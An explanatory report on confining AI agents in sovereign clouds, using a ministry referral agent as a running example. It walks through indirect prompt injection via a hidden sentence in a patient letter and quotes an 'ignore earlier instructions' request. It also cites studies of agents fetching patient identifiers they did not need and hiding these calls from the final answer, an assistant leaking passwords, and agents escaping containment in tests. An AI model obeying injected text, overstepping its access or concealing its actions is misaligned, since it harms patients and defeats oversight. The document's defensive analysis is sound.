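# Isolating AI agents at run time in sovereign clouds: identity, policy and realistic guarantees

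## What has to be isolated, and from whom?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A chatbot running on the same model returns only text, but an agent can open files, query databases, send messages and change records in other systems. Isolating an agent at run time means limiting what it can reach and do while it works, whatever actions the model chooses. The methods come mostly from older computer security: restricted environments for programs, identity checks, written access rules, and processors that encrypt memory.

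Public bodies also worry about the machines the agent runs on. Three companies from outside the European Union control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The laws of those companies' home countries can still apply to them abroad. One answer is a sovereign cloud, a cloud service over which a chosen state or organisation keeps legal, operational and technical control. The owner of an agent in such a cloud has to both restrain the agent and shield it from the people who run the machines.

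### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it acts on that text in a loop. It gives the model the user's request, the organisation's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, a request to another program that names the tool and gives details such as which file to open. The software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads on the next turn. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a call.

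Suppose a health ministry runs an agent in its national sovereign cloud, and a doctor asks it to summarise a patient's file and book a referral to a cardiologist. The model proposes a call to open the file and receives its contents. It then queries the booking system for free appointments, picks one, proposes the booking, receives a confirmation and writes the summary. No programmer specified the order of these steps. If the file had mentioned an earlier scan at another hospital, the model might have looked for that scan first.

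Access control was developed for software more predictable than AI agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that in a conventional distributed system, programmers fix the sequence of calls in code and keep it separate from untrusted data. An agent's sequence of calls is determined at run time, from text that mixes instructions with outside material. Their example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, which it can process locally or send to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another company, and permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to transmit it. Completing the task therefore doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority.

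The usual mechanisms attach permissions to an identity. An employee's role gives access to certain databases, and a program gets access to a service by presenting an API key, which is a secret string. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) objects that an agent with valid access can still fetch information it does not need, or share it with the wrong tool. The ministry's agent is authorised to use the patient database, but its role does not determine whether it needs a particular record for a particular doctor at a given time.

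Nobody knows an agent's path in advance, so an administrator who grants permissions beforehand has to cover all the likely paths, which makes the permissions broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of the code-hosting site GitHub. If a user logs in with one common type of token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository the user can reach. Agents also use the excess permissions. The same paper cites a test of 11 agents over 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more privilege than the job needed in over 30% of cases.

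Reviewing permissions one at a time also misses some risks. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes how permissions that look harmless individually can add up to a risk. The ministry's agent is allowed to read patient files, and to send messages so that it can arrange appointments. A reviewer would probably approve each permission, but together they let the agent send a patient's record to anyone in the world.

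### An instruction in the patient's file

Broad permissions are more alarming because the agent may act on instructions that do not come from the doctor. Suppose the file includes a letter from an outside clinic, and somebody has added a sentence to it, in white type on a white page, telling any AI assistant to send the complete record to an address abroad. The doctor does not see the sentence, but the model reads it and may propose a tool call to do so.

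The letter is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker who never deals with the agent places text in material it reads, and the text makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* illustrates the direct form with a hospital example, in which a user types a request to ignore earlier instructions and list every patient with HIV.

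Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent SQL injection by passing the user's input separately, so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that language models may have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old class of flaw in which a privileged program acts on behalf of an unprivileged attacker.

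*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, some with healthcare tools. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply gave no hint of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The attackers had the unusual advantages of reading the conversation beforehand and knowing the exact action they had to trigger, so the researchers treat the figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and make no claim about real-world frequencies.

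Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, in which attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and never in 129 browser scenarios. This progress may be enough for many uses, but a ministry is in a harder position because an attacker who can get letters into thousands of files needs only one of them to work. Attackers are also becoming more professional. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks.

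Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) also argue, in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, that better training cannot close the gap completely. They start from an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Nothing about the email's form is suspicious, and the agent cannot tell from the text whether the approval happened. A rule that ignores all such claims blocks the genuine ones, while a rule that accepts them lets in any attacker who can write the same sentence. To test existing filters, they wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, with a false claim of authority in one version and a neutral remark in the other. Two detection programs scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers searched for contexts that would make a forbidden action look proper, their success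 rate against an email assistant rose from under 1% to 96.7%.

The argument is informal and depends on the premise that the agent has no evidence beyond the text when it decides. A ministry can change that by keeping its approvals in a separate system that the letter's author cannot write to, and having ordinary software look them up. David C reaches roughly the same conclusion, recommending safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. The post also cites a rule of thumb from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. For the referral, this rule is safe but rather restrictive. Once the agent has opened the outside clinic's letter, it may do only what the ministry would let that clinic do, which probably does not include booking the appointment.

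### What makes a cloud sovereign

"Sovereignty" has no settled meaning. Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* takes its title from a count of the word in a European Commission proposal. A workable definition covers where the data and the computation sit, who operates the service, and whose law binds that operator. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, which grew out of a tender for the EU's own institutions, has criteria for each. Evaluators check whether storage and processing stay within European jurisdictions, whether European staff can run and maintain the service without a foreign vendor, how exposed the provider is to foreign laws with cross-border reach, and whether the customer alone controls the encryption keys.

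Data residency is much narrower and covers only the physical location of stored data. TechTarget's *How to navigate data sovereignty for AI compliance* separates it from whose laws apply and who holds the keys. Suppose the ministry's files sit on a server in its own capital, run by a subsidiary of an American company. The data is stored entirely within the country, but under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can order American providers to hand over data wherever it is. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) cites Canada's warning that data in a cloud may fall under foreign law regardless of where the infrastructure is, and notes that SecNumCloud, the qualification of France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, is partly meant to protect against such extraterritorial laws.

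Agents widen the difference because their data moves. On every turn of the loop, the software sends the model the text gathered so far, which for the referral includes the patient's file. If the model runs in another country, the file goes there several times in one task, even though the stored copy stays in its home country. TechTarget's *Sovereign AI requires extending governance to AI layer* describes two less obvious routes. A gateway that normally sends requests to a local model may switch to another region at peak load, and logs and debugging traces may flow to a monitoring service that a foreign company hosts.

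Large providers now sell "sovereign" versions of their clouds. In the European Commission's view, these do not solve the core problem, because foreign law still applies to the service and the provider can still degrade or interrupt it. The Commission's proposal would sort cloud services into four assurance levels. The Commission also wants to build up European suppliers, so it is hardly a neutral judge of their competitors. Its legal point holds regardless, because a subsidiary with a local data centre and local staff is still controlled by its parent company, and the parent is still subject to the courts of its home country.

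### Six adversaries

A claim that the ministry's agent is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker. Six attackers are worth separating, and each has a different route to the patient's record.

| Adversary | Position | Route to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | Anyone who can write something the agent will read | The hidden sentence makes the agent send the file abroad |
| The agent itself | Holds the tools and credentials for the task | With no attacker involved, it opens files it does not need or passes data to an outside service |
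| Another tenant | A different customer whose programs share the same physical machine | Its program breaks out of its own confinement and reads the agent's memory or files |
| The cloud operator | Controls the host machines and the software beneath the agent | An administrator copies memory or disks, or alters what the agent runs |
| A foreign government | Has legal power over the operator or its parent company | It orders the operator to hand over the file, or to cut the service off |
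| A careless policy author | Writes the ministry's own rules | A rule lets the agent send messages and forgets to limit the recipients |

The agent belongs on the list even if its maker and its owner mean well. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which an AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file, read all the variables on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords. That is a single anecdote, but *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment with medical data. Five models received clinical tasks that required no names or other identifiers, along with a tool that returned identifiers anyway. Marker strings planted in 100 synthetic patient records showed where the data went. Across the three stricter of four sets of written instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro called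 the tool needlessly in 24.4% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 never did, and GPT-5.5 did so only under the two loosest sets.

With the same stricter instructions, the three weaker models made the needless call in only 0.3–1.3% of trials after a plain request, but in 43–76% when the user claimed, without proof, that the workflow had approval. Lee and colleagues did not test injected text, so the results do not show what the sentence in the letter would have achieved, although a competent attacker would put just such a false claim there. Under the strictest instructions, the marker strings were missing from the final answer after roughly half to nine tenths of the tool calls, so the doctor who read only the summary would not have noticed those calls.

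The cloud operator and the foreign government use the same access but respond to different defences. Contracts, audits and the threat of prosecution deter a dishonest administrator, but they do little against an order that the operator's own courts will enforce. The Commission's proposal also lists dangers that don't involve reading files, among them sabotage, embargoes and political coercion. A confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts against the operator, may keep the patient's record unreadable, but it can't prevent the machine from being switched off.

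The policy author is perhaps the most common of the six adversaries. On an ordinary computer, a developer knows what a program does and can write rules to fit it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent has no such program or developer, only a user who types a task and may know nothing about security. Software will enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. The injected sentence also succeeds most easily where the rule about messages is already too loose, so the first adversary on the list often depends on a mistake by the policy author.

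### Default deny, least privilege, complete mediation

Much of the answer comes from three old principles of computer security. All three assume an enforcement point, which is a component that every request must pass through and that allows or blocks each request according to a policy. The policy is a set of machine-readable rules about which agent may do what, to which resource, under which conditions.

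Default deny means the enforcement point blocks every request that no rule allows. In the ministry, no rule allows sending records to a foreign address, so the call fails even if nobody foresaw the white sentence in the letter. The alternative, a list of forbidden things, goes out of date. David C warns against filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording them.

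Under least privilege, an agent holds only the permissions that its task requires. For the referral, this means reading one patient's file and booking one cardiology appointment, with no general messaging tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that nobody can hijack an agent into sending email if it cannot send email. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of permissions for each single task to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, and explains that companies settled for broader roles because no one could reissue an employee's permissions for every job. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software could now compute the permissions when it assigns the work. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may discover only halfway through which resources it needs, and that different plans for the same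 goal need different permissions. The minimum therefore depends on a plan that may not exist yet when the doctor submits the request.

Complete mediation requires checking every request, with no way to bypass the check and without relying on earlier approvals. If the booking tool forwards the patient's summary to the cardiologist's clinic, that transfer needs its own check, and so does a delayed retry after the doctor has cancelled the referral. Agents create more ways to bypass the check because one tool call can set off effects in other tools, other agents and outside services, where the check on the first call no longer applies.

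There is some evidence that checking tool calls before execution works. Lee and colleagues tested three gates on the calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed under the strictest instructions. Without a gate, the agent accessed identifiers that the task did not need and the answer did not reveal in 3.72% of trials. All three gates reduced this to about zero. The simplest, a fixed rule based on the type of task, did as well as a gate that consulted a second model and blocked no legitimate calls. The two gates that relied on a model wrongly blocked 0.6% and 1.3% of legitimate calls. These are best-case results, because the researchers gave the gates the same definition of necessity that they had used to label the tasks. A ministry would have to write that definition itself for every kind of task it gives the agent.

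Even a good rule about which calls an agent may make does not control what the permitted calls contain. The referral form probably has a free-text box for the cardiologist, which the agent is allowed to fill in. If the letter contains an instruction to copy the whole record into that box and the agent follows it, the request goes to an approved recipient through an approved tool, so all three principles permit it unless a rule also covers what the box may contain.

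## What do sovereignty rules require of the place where an agent runs?

The ministry's policy limits what its agent may do, but not whose machines the agent may run on. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, COM(2026) 502 of 3 June 2026, would largely determine that for public bodies in the EU. It would require them to buy cloud services at whichever of its four "Union assurance levels" matches the sensitivity of their work.

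In 2025 the Commission put out a tender for cloud services for its own use, with eight sovereignty criteria, and in April 2026 it awarded the contracts to four groups of mostly European suppliers. The Act would set conditions for the whole public sector. These conditions are cumulative, so a service that misses one requirement at a level cannot claim that level or any higher one.

### The four levels

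The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) require the provider, at every level, to have its legal seat and infrastructure in the EU and to keep customer data there. "Customer data" covers whatever a public body puts into the service, including login credentials, and whatever its use of the service produces, including metadata and telemetry. For the referral agent, that means the patient's file, the text sent to the model on each turn, the results of tool calls, and the tokens that give the agent access to the booking system. The levels differ mainly in who may work on the service, who may own it and who controls its software.

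| Level | Staff | Ownership | Software | Share of public-sector use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | Foreign owner allowed | No inventory required | About 70% |
| 2 | In the EU; EU citizens available if the customer needs them | Foreign owner allowed if it cannot reach data or disrupt the service | Full inventory; source-code audits of security-relevant foreign components | About 20% |
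| 3 | EU citizens | EU control, or control from a country the Commission has recognised | As level 2 | About 9% |
| 4 | EU citizens | EU control, no exceptions | No foreign party may control how a component develops | About 1% |

The shares are the Commission's working assumptions. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq puts them at roughly 70% for level 1, 20% for level 2 and 1% for level 4, which leaves about 9% for level 3.

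American companies with European data centres can meet Level 1. Its one real test of foreign law is that a provider under foreign control must show that its home country does not require it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before they are known to have been exploited. Presumably the worry is that a government could use early reports to exploit the flaws itself.

At level 1 the provider certifies its own compliance. The other levels require an independent audit with a yearly review, and the provider chooses and pays the auditor. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, the rapporteurs who lead the European Parliament's work on the proposal, see a risk of "label shopping" and want accredited auditors working to common standards.

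Under the Commission's text, the ministry's level would depend on an assessment of public services that each member state would carry out every two years. The assessment would weigh how sensitive the data is and the consequences of foreign access to it or of an interruption. Services that matter to public order would need level 2, 3 or 4, and the Commission could overrule an assessment it found too lax. A ministry could still buy outside the scheme if no recognised service met its needs, if a recent tender had drawn no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Public bodies may use these exceptions often because there are few European suppliers.

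### An American order for a European server

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters largely because of the American CLOUD Act of 2018. The act requires a provider served with a warrant or another legal order to hand over the communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whichever country they are stored in. Congress passed it while Microsoft was contesting a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin, and the new wording ended that case. The act lets a provider ask the court to cancel an order, but only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and compliance would break the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States.

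In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened. His answer describes the legal position fairly, since most customers will probably never face an order to hand over their data, but the provider cannot promise that they won't.

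Levels 2 and 3 treat this exposure differently. At level 2, an American-owned provider can qualify if it prevents its home government from reaching customer data. For providers under foreign control, the European Commission suggests that auditors look for proof that the company is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a request for access, even to encrypted data. It is hard to see how such a company could be legally unable to comply while the statute binds its parent. The provider therefore has to rely mainly on technical inability, so it must not hold the encryption keys and its parent must have no way to log in.

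Level 3 depends instead on who controls the company. The Mondaq briefing concludes that technical protection alone would not allow a US-incorporated company to meet that test, and that its realistic option is a joint venture with a European partner, such as the one between Google and the Thales subsidiary S3NS. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of the file, has conceded that American firms would find it very difficult to reach the top levels while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

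European ownership removes a foreign court's leverage over the operator, but it does not stop a dishonest administrator of any nationality from reading an unprotected patient file. Making the operator technically unable to read the file protects against both, as long as the technology works. This is harder than it looks for the ministry's agent, because the file has to be in readable form somewhere in the machine while the model summarises it, and the operator must be unable to read it there.

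China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data in mainland China and to pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. Foreign clouds work there through local companies. Microsoft's Azure, for example, is run by the Chinese operator 21Vianet. This arrangement resembles a European joint venture in which a local company operates foreign software, and both protect customers against foreign governments but not against their own.

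### Why availability is a sovereignty question

The CLOUD Act debate is about secrecy, but a government can also cut off a service without reading any data. The Mondaq briefing describes a case from 12 June 2026, nine days after the Commission published its proposal. The US Department of Commerce issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own staff, from two of the company's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

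The department did not publish the legal basis for the directive, and Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding that it expected to resolve. The company has since released newer models in the same line, so the cut-off was not permanent. But European customers had no notice and no means of appeal. Encryption and local data storage would not have helped, because the order applied to people's access to the model regardless of where they kept their data.

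How exposed an agent is to such an order depends on where its model's weights are stored. Weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. If the ministry's agent sends its requests to a vendor's servers, the vendor can stop answering. If the ministry has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on a server in its own capital, a foreign government can block later versions and technical support, but it can't remotely control the copy already there. A proprietary model that a European cloud hosts under licence falls between these two cases. The machines would keep running, but a vendor under a similar order would probably have to withdraw the licence.

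The obvious precaution is to keep a second model in reserve. The European Commission's list of audit evidence includes a similar measure for software. Providers should identify and test alternatives and plan how to switch to them. Where no equivalent exists, they should find a substitute that keeps a minimum of functions working. For an agent, switching models also affects security. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b fetched patient identifiers it did not need, while Claude Opus 4.8 did not. A ministry that changed models overnight would keep its service but could lose some of the restraint it relied on. Its enforcement point therefore has to be strict enough for the least reliable model it might fall back on.

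The same difference lends some support to critics of the stricter levels. The trade association techUK argues in *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* that public bodies would lose access to the best technology because Europe cannot supply enough of its own. techUK speaks for British companies that stand to lose contracts, so its estimate of the cost to the UK, about £20 billion over five years, is not neutral. But the concern is reasonable for agents in particular, if the models a ministry can run under its own control are also easier to trick.

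### What each level demands of an agent

The assurance criteria do not mention AI agents, so applying them to one takes some interpretation. The table below applies them to the referral agent, assuming the ministry buys model hosting as part of its cloud service.

| Level | Where the model runs | Keys | Logs and traces | Can a foreign party switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On servers in the EU, under any owner | No specific rule | In the EU, unless the ministry asks otherwise | Yes |
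| 2 | The same, with operating staff in the EU | In the EU and out of a foreign owner's reach | As level 1, with all technical support from inside the EU | The provider must prevent it |
| 3 | With an operator under EU control, or from a recognised country | In the EU | As level 2, with only EU citizens running the service | Foreign software vendors could still stop updates |
| 4 | With an operator under EU control | In the EU | Sensitive data stays in the EU with no opt-out | Only by withholding the model or the hardware |

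From level 2 upwards, the European Commission requires the cryptographic material that a service depends on to be in the EU. No level requires the customer to be the only holder of the keys, although the Commission did ask, in guidance for its own cloud purchases, whether the customer alone controlled them. A European operator at level 4 could therefore hold the keys to the ministry's data and still comply. If the ministry wanted exclusive control, it would have to require that in its contract.

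According to the list of audit evidence, the ban on moving customer data out of the EU also covers encrypted data, unless the public body approves the transfer. An architect would therefore need that approval before storing encrypted agent logs outside the EU.

The opt-out at levels 1 to 3 is a weak point for agents. Data must stay in the EU unless the public body "explicitly requires otherwise", which it may do before, during or after configuring the service. The text does not define "explicitly". Suppose a ministry administrator changes one line in a long configuration file and enables a gateway that sends model requests outside the EU at peak load. The provider could argue that the ministry asked for the transfer, although nobody there meant to send patient files abroad. The safest course is to block non-EU regions at the ministry's own enforcement point, where a change in the provider's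 settings has no effect.

Logs are more sensitive for agents than for most software. An ordinary service might record that a certain user opened a certain page, but a useful trace of an agent contains the text the model read and the details of each tool call, so the trace of the referral includes much of the patient's file. According to techUK, the Parliament's rapporteurs would relax the rules on keeping telemetry and metadata in the EU. That would be a modest change for a storage service, but if an agent's traces count as telemetry, it could allow patient data to be stored outside the EU.

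### Agents in the text of the Act

The Act defines an AI agent roughly as an AI system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy and uses tools to reach its goals. It mainly funds agents, through a research programme that would support secure European platforms for running them in large numbers and methods for testing them. A recital in the European Commission's proposal excludes the AI system and its underlying model from the regulated cloud service and includes only the delivery of that system to the customer. Read literally, this would let a ministry run an American or Chinese model on a level 4 cloud, where strict rules on foreign control apply to the rest of the software. The criteria also exclude hardware, including the mostly foreign chips that the model runs on.

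The Act also barely covers what an agent does with its own permissions. In the earlier example, a hidden sentence in a letter tells the agent to send the record abroad. The duty to keep data in the EU binds the cloud provider and its subcontractors, but the agent belongs to the ministry and uses the ministry's credentials, so the transfer looks to the provider like a customer sending its own data. The required audit evidence does include measures ensuring that data goes only to subcontractors and to recipients "expressly authorised" by the public body. A list of permitted destinations at the enforcement point would be a natural way to meet that requirement. However, the criteria do not specify whether a call that a hijacked agent makes with valid credentials counts as authorised, and the provider has good reason to think it does.

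The levels contain no rule on how strongly a provider must isolate one customer's programs from another's. They leave this to a cybersecurity certificate, which must offer at least "substantial" assurance at levels 2 and 3 and "high" assurance at level 4. The European certification scheme for cloud services does not exist yet, so national schemes would apply in the meantime, where there are any. The protection of the ministry's agent from another customer's hostile program on the same machine would thus depend on a different set of rules, which may vary from country to country.

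### Parliament's draft and shared infrastructure

The two rapporteurs' draft report, presented in November 2026, would replace much of the member states' discretion over levels with a common list. Critical healthcare information, social security records and tax records would need level 3, and classified information would need level 4. States could depart from the list only if they notified the Commission and documented their reasons. Under the Commission's version, a government could place the referral agent at level 2 after its own assessment, and an American-owned cloud might then qualify. The agent would probably need an operator under European control under the rapporteurs' list, because it reads patient files.

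The draft would also extend the scheme to private companies in critical sectors such as energy, banking and health. These companies would have to judge which of their activities need level 2, 3 or 4. Where critical and non-critical activities share infrastructure, a clause that techUK quotes would let a company show compliance through "effective technical, organisational or contractual segregation", provided that this does not undermine the safeguards for the critical activity.

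The clause could save a private hospital group a great deal of money. The group might run its referral agent on the same server cluster as its canteen's ordering system, and it would not have to move the ordering system to a sovereign cloud if it could show that the two were separate. However, because the clause uses the word "or", a contract could be enough on a literal reading, and a contract between two departments does not stop a program that has broken out of its sandbox. The condition about safeguards may rule that reading out, but the clause does not define "effective". A company that wants to be sure of passing an audit should prepare technical evidence, such as separate virtual machines, separate keys and a record of attempts to cross between them.

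The clause is in the article on private entities, so the ministry could not rely on it. The Commission's rule for public buyers limits an authority whose activities matter to public order to services at levels 2 to 4, with no matching exception for the authority's less sensitive work.

None of this is law yet, and the draft from the Council of member states excludes defence and national security, while the rapporteurs put both at level 4. Matheson gives provisional dates of mid-March 2027 for the committee vote and April 2027 for the full Parliament's vote, after which Parliament and the Council must agree on a common text. Another briefing on Mondaq gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption. Because the Act would apply one year after it enters into force, its levels would not bind the ministry before the end of 2028. The ministry could then have up to 12 more months to move from a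 cloud that fails the assessment, or six if the rapporteurs prevail. It can already use the levels as a checklist for contracts, and a five-year cloud contract signed now would still be in force when they take effect.

### Logging and human oversight under the AI Act

A different European law, the AI Act of 2024, deals with how AI systems behave. It has no rules on sovereignty, as the European Commission notes in its proposal. It requires "high-risk" systems to log events automatically and to be designed so that people can supervise and stop them. Organisations that use such a system must assign competent staff to oversee it and must keep its logs for at least six months.

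The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists by name. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but neither requires a hospital or a ministry to log what its agent does.

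For the referral agent, the classification matters more than the date. The list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and sorting emergency patients by urgency. An agent that summarises a file and books a free appointment is probably not on it. If the ministry later lets the agent decide which patients see the cardiologist first, the agent could become high-risk even if the model and the cloud stay the same.

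Logging and human oversight are worth having in either case, and the two laws fit together here. Six months of agent logs would be a large store of medical data, which the Cloud and AI Development Act would require to stay in the EU along with the patient files. For oversight, the ministry also needs a stop switch that its own staff can use even when the vendor is unreachable, and that cuts off the agent's access to files and tools as well as to the model. On the day of the June suspension, only a company following an order from its own government could stop or restart the two Claude models.

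## How does a sandbox confine an agent?

The assurance levels do not specify how strongly a provider must separate programs that share a machine, so the ministry has to choose that boundary itself. The choice matters most when the agent runs code. Suppose the outside clinic sends the patient's blood results as a scanned table, and the referral agent writes a short Python script to extract the numbers. If the letter also contains hidden instructions, they may affect what the script does. Geiger (2026), in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, points out that a coding agent has to run commands, read and write files and open network connections, and that a program controlled by an attacker has the same abilities.

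A sandbox limits what the script can reach. The operating system or the processor enforces the limits without involving the model, so they apply whether the script is harmless or hostile.

### Containers and the shared kernel

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and network connections. To open a file, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 kinds of system call. A container is a group of ordinary programs with a restricted view of the machine. The Linux kernel gives the container its own list of processes, file tree and network connections, and caps its memory and processor time. The Python script in the container can't see another customer's programs because the kernel leaves them off the container's process list.

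The script can still read everything in the container, including any credentials. Kubernetes, which most cloud providers use to run containers across many machines, puts a token for its own control interface into each container unless an administrator turns this off. A new container can usually connect to any address on the internet. It can also make most system calls to the kernel, which it shares with every other container on the machine. Podala Narasimha (2026) notes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single vulnerability in this shared kernel is enough for an escape. An attacker who escaped could read other tenants' files.

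### System-call filters and file rules

Two Linux features limit what a container's code can request from the kernel. The first, seccomp, attaches a filter to a program, and the kernel runs it on every system call before carrying out the call. The filter can allow the call, refuse it, kill the program or hand the decision to another program. A typical filter blocks calls that load new kernel code or attach disks, which a script for reading blood results never needs. But the filter receives only the type of call and some raw numbers. A file's name is stored elsewhere in the program's memory, so seccomp can't allow access to one file and block another.

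Landlock limits which files an agent can use. Before the agent starts, the software that launches it gives the kernel a list of directories and their permitted uses, and the kernel refuses any other use. Every program the agent starts inherits these limits, and none can loosen them later. An example list from the software company Red Hat lets the agent write only to its working directory and a temporary one. A list that allows too much weakens the protection. Red Hat says the kernel would refuse to open the system file /etc/passwd, but its example appears to make the whole /etc directory readable.

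Red Hat argues that a manipulated agent can get around controls in its own software but not controls in the kernel. This holds for prompt injection, which only changes what the agent tries to do, but not for an agent that exploits a kernel bug through a permitted call, because it is then attacking the code that enforces the rules. According to NVIDIA (2026), several leading AI labs have recently reported agents breaking out of their containment during tests, so the ministry should probably take the possibility seriously.

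### A second kernel: gVisor

gVisor, originally a Google project, puts another kernel between the script and the real one. When the script makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and does the work itself, with its own code for files, memory and networking. It passes only a small set of simpler requests to the host's kernel. If the script tries to exploit a bug in some obscure Linux network option, the attempt fails because Linux never receives the request. The attacker first needs a bug in gVisor and then another in the few host calls that gVisor makes.

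Podala Narasimha warns that the detour slows programs that make many system calls, citing a 2019 study of gVisor, *The True Cost of Containing*, by Young and colleagues. They found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and opening files took 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked its file handling, so the second figure is probably too high now.

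Programs that mostly compute lose much less performance. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes the overhead as negligible for work on graphics processors, which run most AI models. For this work, gVisor forwards the program's requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, so the sandbox's security also depends on that driver having no exploitable bugs.

### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the rest of the computer. Ordinary virtual machines start slowly because they imitate a whole PC. Firecracker, which Amazon wrote for its service that runs customers' short programs on demand, leaves out nearly all of the imitation hardware. Amazon's specification allows at most 125 milliseconds to boot and 5 MiB of extra memory per machine, not counting what the guest's own kernel uses. Kata Containers applies the idea to Kubernetes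 by running each pod, a group of containers that run together, in its own small virtual machine. Administrators can still manage pods as usual.

A script that breaks the kernel inside a virtual machine controls only that machine. To escape, it must exploit a bug in the host's virtualisation software, which is much smaller than a full kernel and exposes far fewer functions to attack.

| Boundary | What the agent's code can reach | What must have no exploitable bugs | Cost |
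|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The container's files, most system calls, usually the whole internet | The host's kernel | Almost none |
| Container with seccomp and Landlock | Listed directories and permitted system calls | The parts of the host's kernel behind those calls | Too small to notice in most programs |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel | gVisor and the host calls it makes | Slower system calls and file access |
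| Firecracker or Kata | A private kernel and a few virtual devices | The virtualisation software and the processor | Boot time, and memory for a kernel per sandbox |

These boundaries only protect the machine from the agent. An administrator who controls the host can still read the memory of a container, a gVisor sandbox or an ordinary virtual machine.

### Start-up time and warm pools

Start-up time matters because a careful operator creates a new sandbox for every task. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox which persists across users lets one session contaminate another. In the ministry, a reused sandbox might still contain one patient's blood results when the next doctor's request arrives.

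Operators avoid the delay by keeping a warm pool of unused sandboxes that are already running. The Kubernetes community's Agent Sandbox project adds such pools to Kubernetes, along with a standard way to request a sandbox with a stable identity. Google's managed version uses gVisor and, according to Podala Narasimha, supplies a sandbox in under a second. The small open-source project agentkernel reports that getting one of its own Kubernetes sandboxes takes roughly 100 milliseconds from a warm pool and roughly 2–5 seconds without one.

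Newer measurements mostly compare processors. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave started sandboxes more than three times faster on NVIDIA's Vera chip than on a leading x86 processor, and completed the agent loop 1.8 times faster. One rack held over 11,000 agent environments. A data centre can use these numbers to choose hardware, but not to choose between gVisor and Kata.

The speed difference between the two is unlikely to matter for the referral agent, which spends most of its time waiting for the model. Even if gVisor added a quarter of a millisecond each time the script opened a file, opening a thousand files would take only a quarter of a second longer.

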